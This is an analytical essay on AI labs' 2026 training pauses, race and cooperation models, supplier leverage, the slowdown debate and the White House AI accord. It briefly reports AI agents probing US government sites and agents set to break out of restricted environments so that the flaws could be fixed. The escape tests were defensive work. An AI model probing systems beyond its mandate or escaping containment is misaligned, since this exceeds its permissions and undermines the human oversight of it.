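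### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had announced larger compute deals than any other independent lab, yet it paused some of its most advanced work twice in three months.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks, announced 18 August | 20 September to 1 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
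| What continued or came back first | Smaller training runs; safety work had priority in restarting | ChatGPT and the public API |
| Left unfinished | The largest planned run stayed on hold | OpenAI abandoned one training run |
| Cost in dollars | Not stated | Not stated |

The "two weeks" figure understates the first slowdown, because OpenAI had already stopped some research after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next model, were still on hold in mid-August because they had not yet met stricter security requirements. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had begun or when work would return to its normal pace.

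OpenAI's second pause followed another security incident, and the company announced it five days after it began. The dates come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November. The pause also covered running the newest models with tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Days after announcing it, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

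OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Its plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 allows a rough estimate. If half of that was for research and all research had stopped, the first pause would have affected about $1 billion of compute and the second about $0.75 billion. If OpenAI recovered 60% of this, it would have lost roughly $0.7 billion, or a little over 1% of its compute budget for the year. The true figure could be lower, because some research continued, or higher, because some work stayed on hold for longer.

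These pauses show that large commitments don't prevent a lab from stopping for a week or two. If commitments decided which labs pause, Anthropic should have been more willing to stop than the other lab, because it was the more cautious buyer. In August it insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, although 北京商报 reports that it halted non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. But the two labs had different incidents and safeguards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of their contracts.

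Neither pause lasted long enough to test the effects that should matter most. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, so its revenue probably suffered little and its recovery rate had no time to fall. Lenders had no reason to worry about missed payments. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers and had specific security flaws to fix, so it might have paused under any contract.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the cost of unused chips led OpenAI to resume training sooner. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before training resumed. That suggests it was waiting for better safeguards. But in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the AI evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities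 in OpenAI's internal systems, and they had not verified the company's fixes by late October.

The largest training run, which OpenAI was still holding back in August, would be a better test because it presumably needed the most reserved compute. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how long the run would wait or how it was using the chips in the meantime. Future pauses may provide longer examples, since Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI said in September it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

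## Does concentrated supply make safety agreements easier or harder?

A lab that pauses alone either pays for idle chips or loses them to a rival. Several labs might therefore prefer to slow down together, yet each refuse to go first. An agreement would solve this if enough labs joined and kept to it. Concentrated supply might help by reducing the number of labs that need to join, but it might also make each lab more anxious about its place in the queue for chips.

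### Why fewer racers might be safer

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing.

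If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the best two matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by a margin L. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − L, which is also about what it could then expect to earn. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It holds back as long as

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − L

so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = L ÷ e

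or full safety if L is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the average gap between the two most capable teams. The table assumes capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Average lead | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
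| 2 | 0.67 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 53% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 82% | 65% |

Five competing teams that don't much mind losing are safer than three that hate it. Capacity reservations could affect both how far ahead the leading lab is and how much labs mind losing. A lab with far more compute than its rivals has a larger lead and can take more care. Shareholdings make labs mind losing less. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, so it loses less if Anthropic wins.

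Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With three teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster drops from 53% to 33% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team learns that the race is close. Publishing how much compute each lab has reserved would help regulators, but it could also show a lab that it can take the lead by skipping just one safety precaution.

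### Keeping a promise when rivals meet again

Labs in the race model choose their safety level once, but real labs release models every few months and can punish a rival that breaks its word. Economists have a standard model of this for firms that fix prices. N equal firms sell the same product and share a total profit of 1 in each period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and everyone earns nothing from then on. If d is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned next period, the firms keep to the agreement when

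(1 ÷ N) ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 1

which means that d must be at least 1 − 1/N. If cheating stays hidden for k periods, the cheat collects the whole profit k times and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 1 − 1/N.

| Firms | Discount factor needed if rivals notice after one period | If they notice after four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

When there are fewer firms, they can therefore cooperate with less patience, but detecting cheating quickly matters at least as much. Ten firms that notice cheating immediately need no more patience than three that take four periods to notice it.

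The analogy with safety is loose, because a lab that skips safety tests doesn't win every customer overnight. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team earns nothing in any round when it is caught. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, and safety costs nothing beyond the lost speed, a single unsafe team gains unless its chance of being caught is at least 22% with three teams, 27% with five and 30% with ten. The number of labs matters much less in this model than in the price-fixing model.

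Cooperation also depends on labs expecting the race to continue. Suppose a lab values next quarter's profit at 95% of this quarter's, but sees a one-in-five chance each quarter that somebody will pull permanently ahead. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is high enough to sustain cooperation among three labs but not among five. If AI that improves itself makes a permanent lead more likely, safety agreements become both more important and harder to keep.

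Punishing a lab that breaks a safety agreement is also difficult. The other labs would do it by racing, which would endanger them too, so the offending lab may doubt that they would follow through.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology, each choosing at every moment how fast to go, from a full pause to top speed. If the hazard is low, firms that start at the same level of safety can't sustain a lasting joint slowdown. At intermediate hazards, racing and slowing down together are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour slowing down together. The model assumes that development has no direct cost, which fits a lab with take-or-pay contracts fairly well, since the lab saves no money by stopping.

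### How a shortage works against an agreement

In the argument so far, concentration means fewer labs. But capacity reservations haven't clearly reduced the number of labs, and a shortage changes how labs behave even when it forces none of them out.

A lab that fears losing its place in the queue books capacity early and then has to deploy quickly to earn the money back. Desperation may also make it careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind has this effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes the prize. The July experiment's payoffs imply that two companies that must each be always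 safe or always unsafe will both choose unsafe if doing so carries less than about a 51% risk of a setback. Between 51% and 92%, either both are safe or both are unsafe. A lab short of chips is behind through no choice of its own, and skipping safety work is one of the few ways it can catch up.

The labs that buy the most compute are not necessarily the most careful. A lab that plans for long safety tests and occasional pauses will forecast lower use than one that plans for none, so with equal money it will book less. The booking system therefore favors labs that expect few safety delays, just as it favors labs that are optimistic about their finances.

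Concentration also leaves decisions about AI to a few labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed a slowdown in September. A leader gains if everyone stops where they are. The same few labs could also use a safety agreement to keep prices high, because the 1 − 1/N condition, in its original form, applies to price-fixing.

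Amodei acknowledges a related tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, offer a more useful test than the number of labs. They name five things that make cooperation more likely:

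- **High trust:** each developer expects the others to cooperate. Having few labs helps, but confidential supply contracts make it hard to know what a rival is preparing.
- **Shared upside:** everyone gains a lot if all cooperate. Shareholdings between labs and suppliers spread those gains.
- **Shared downside:** everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates. Supply makes little difference to this.
- **Low exposure:** a developer loses little if it cooperates and others don't. A shortage makes this worse for a lab that gives up its chips, while a firm reservation protects its place.
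- **Low advantage:** a developer gains little by letting the others cooperate alone. A shortage makes this worse too, because the one lab that doesn't slow down can pick up the compute the others release.

Of the factors listed here, scarcity hurts cooperation most, and it would do so with three labs or with ten. A rule that let a pausing lab keep its reserved capacity, and stopped others from using it in the meantime, would probably help cooperation more than having one or two fewer labs.

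### Could suppliers enforce safety standards?

TSMC, Nvidia or a cloud company could in principle refuse to supply a lab that failed a safety standard. Concentrated supply makes this more plausible, since a lab can't easily replace any of them in a shortage. But the suppliers that are hardest to replace know the least about what labs do.

| Supplier | How easily a lab could replace it | What it can see | Main reason to hesitate |
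|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Hardly at all, with about 90% of leading-edge capacity | Chip designs and the progress of data centres | It sells to chip designers, which supply many labs at once |
| Nvidia | With difficulty if the lab uses only GPUs | The size and timing of orders | Labs would move faster to their own chips |
| Cloud company | More easily, because several compete | Which customer uses which machines, and how heavily | It may run a competing lab |

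TSMC could stop making a chip, but it couldn't tell which of a designer's customers would train a dangerous model on it. A cloud company could detect a very large training run on its own machines, though it wouldn't know how careful the lab was being.

Nvidia would lose little revenue by refusing a customer while others are waiting, because it could sell the same chips to the next buyer. The loss would more likely come later, since a lab it had refused once would have a strong reason to switch to its own chips. In a glut Nvidia would also lose the immediate sale, so a standard that suppliers enforce voluntarily would be weakest when compute is plentiful.

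A supplier acting alone would have limited effect. Anthropic, which uses three kinds of chip, would lose only part of its compute if one supplier cut it off, and would bid for more elsewhere. SpaceXAI, which depends on Nvidia, is more exposed. Suppliers could overcome this limit by acting together, but that would be much riskier legally. American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, but if Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed to boycott any lab that failed a common test, the lab could sue all three.

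A dominant supplier that refuses on its own to supply a lab also takes a legal risk, because the European Commission could treat the refusal as an abuse of dominance. The supplier would then have to justify its safety test. Google would face the most suspicion if it cut off Anthropic, because its own lab would benefit.

A supplier can set safety conditions more easily when it signs a new deal than when it is already bound by an old one. Nvidia already attaches conditions to its guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus, and a lender or guarantor could also require an outside safety audit, much as banks attach conditions to loans. No supplier has announced such a requirement. The surest way to make suppliers act as gatekeepers is a law that binds all of them. Export controls already do this for sales to China, and a public compute reserve would go further.

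Renting data centres from a competitor creates a different sort of leverage. Since SpaceX leases data centres to Anthropic, it could withdraw chips if Anthropic broke a safety agreement, without joining a race itself. That punishment is more believable than the one in the repeated game, but SpaceX would lose the rent. This mutual dependence discourages both sides from ending the arrangement lightly. However, a landlord that is also a rival gains from accusing its tenant, so a neutral party would have to decide whether the tenant had cheated.

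### The slowdown debate of September 2026

Labs began discussing a slowdown well before they had a plan for it. In July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort. In early September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

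On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each lab with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

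If evaluators work inside labs, rivals learn of cheating sooner. In the repeated game, this helps sustain an agreement as much as removing several competitors would. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis each replied in public.

Amodei thought labs would need legal protection to work together. He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting.

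Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies that sell them in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed national class. They argue that subscriptions are less valuable when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to labs asking for regulation or an exemption.

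The plaintiffs' weak point is that four executives who agree with each other in public haven't necessarily made a deal. Antitrust law forbids agreements, but a company may generally consider its rivals' likely behaviour when it decides alone. Having few labs helps here, because three or four can watch each other and slow down without a contract, while ten can't. OpenAI made this kind of permitted decision when it began its second pause two days after the filing.

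The lawsuit could still discourage the talks that would make a slowdown verifiable. To check each other's pace, labs would have to compare training plans and perhaps chip deliveries, and the same information would help them coordinate prices or purchases. That is a good reason to keep any waiver narrow. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could list topics that labs can safely discuss, such as test methods and security incidents, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

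### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated a draft. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord originally had no penalties or timetable.

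*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the signers agreed to in early December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

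None of the accord's commitments limits how fast a company trains or how much compute it uses, but the accord may make an agreement to slow down easier later. An auditor who already knows a lab's systems could check compliance with a limit on pace much sooner than a new auditor could, so cheating would go undetected for less time. On the day of the signing, however, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth, which makes government support for such a limit unlikely for now.

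### Do the signers hold the capacity?

All five labs whose compute Epoch AI tracks signed. Further up the supply chain, most companies did not.

| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs and close followers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX | Chinese labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| Companies that rent out compute | Google, SpaceX | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave |
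| Chip designers | Nvidia, Google | Broadcom, AMD, Amazon |
| Manufacturers | None | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Huang signed for Nvidia, but the accord covers the company's own safety controls and doesn't restrict whom it supplies.

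These gaps do little harm to promises about internal controls, because the controls belong in the labs that train the models. They would do more harm to a limit on pace. Most AI compute goes to other users, so any chips the five labs gave up would return to a market with many other buyers.

The Chinese labs limit how long the signers could slow down. Their best open models are three to seven months behind, so a longer pause might let them catch up. But some of their progress may come from distilling the leaders' models, in which case they would slow down too.

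Microsoft and Amazon are the more immediate gap. Both already own data centres and can rent compute to a lab that has promised nothing.
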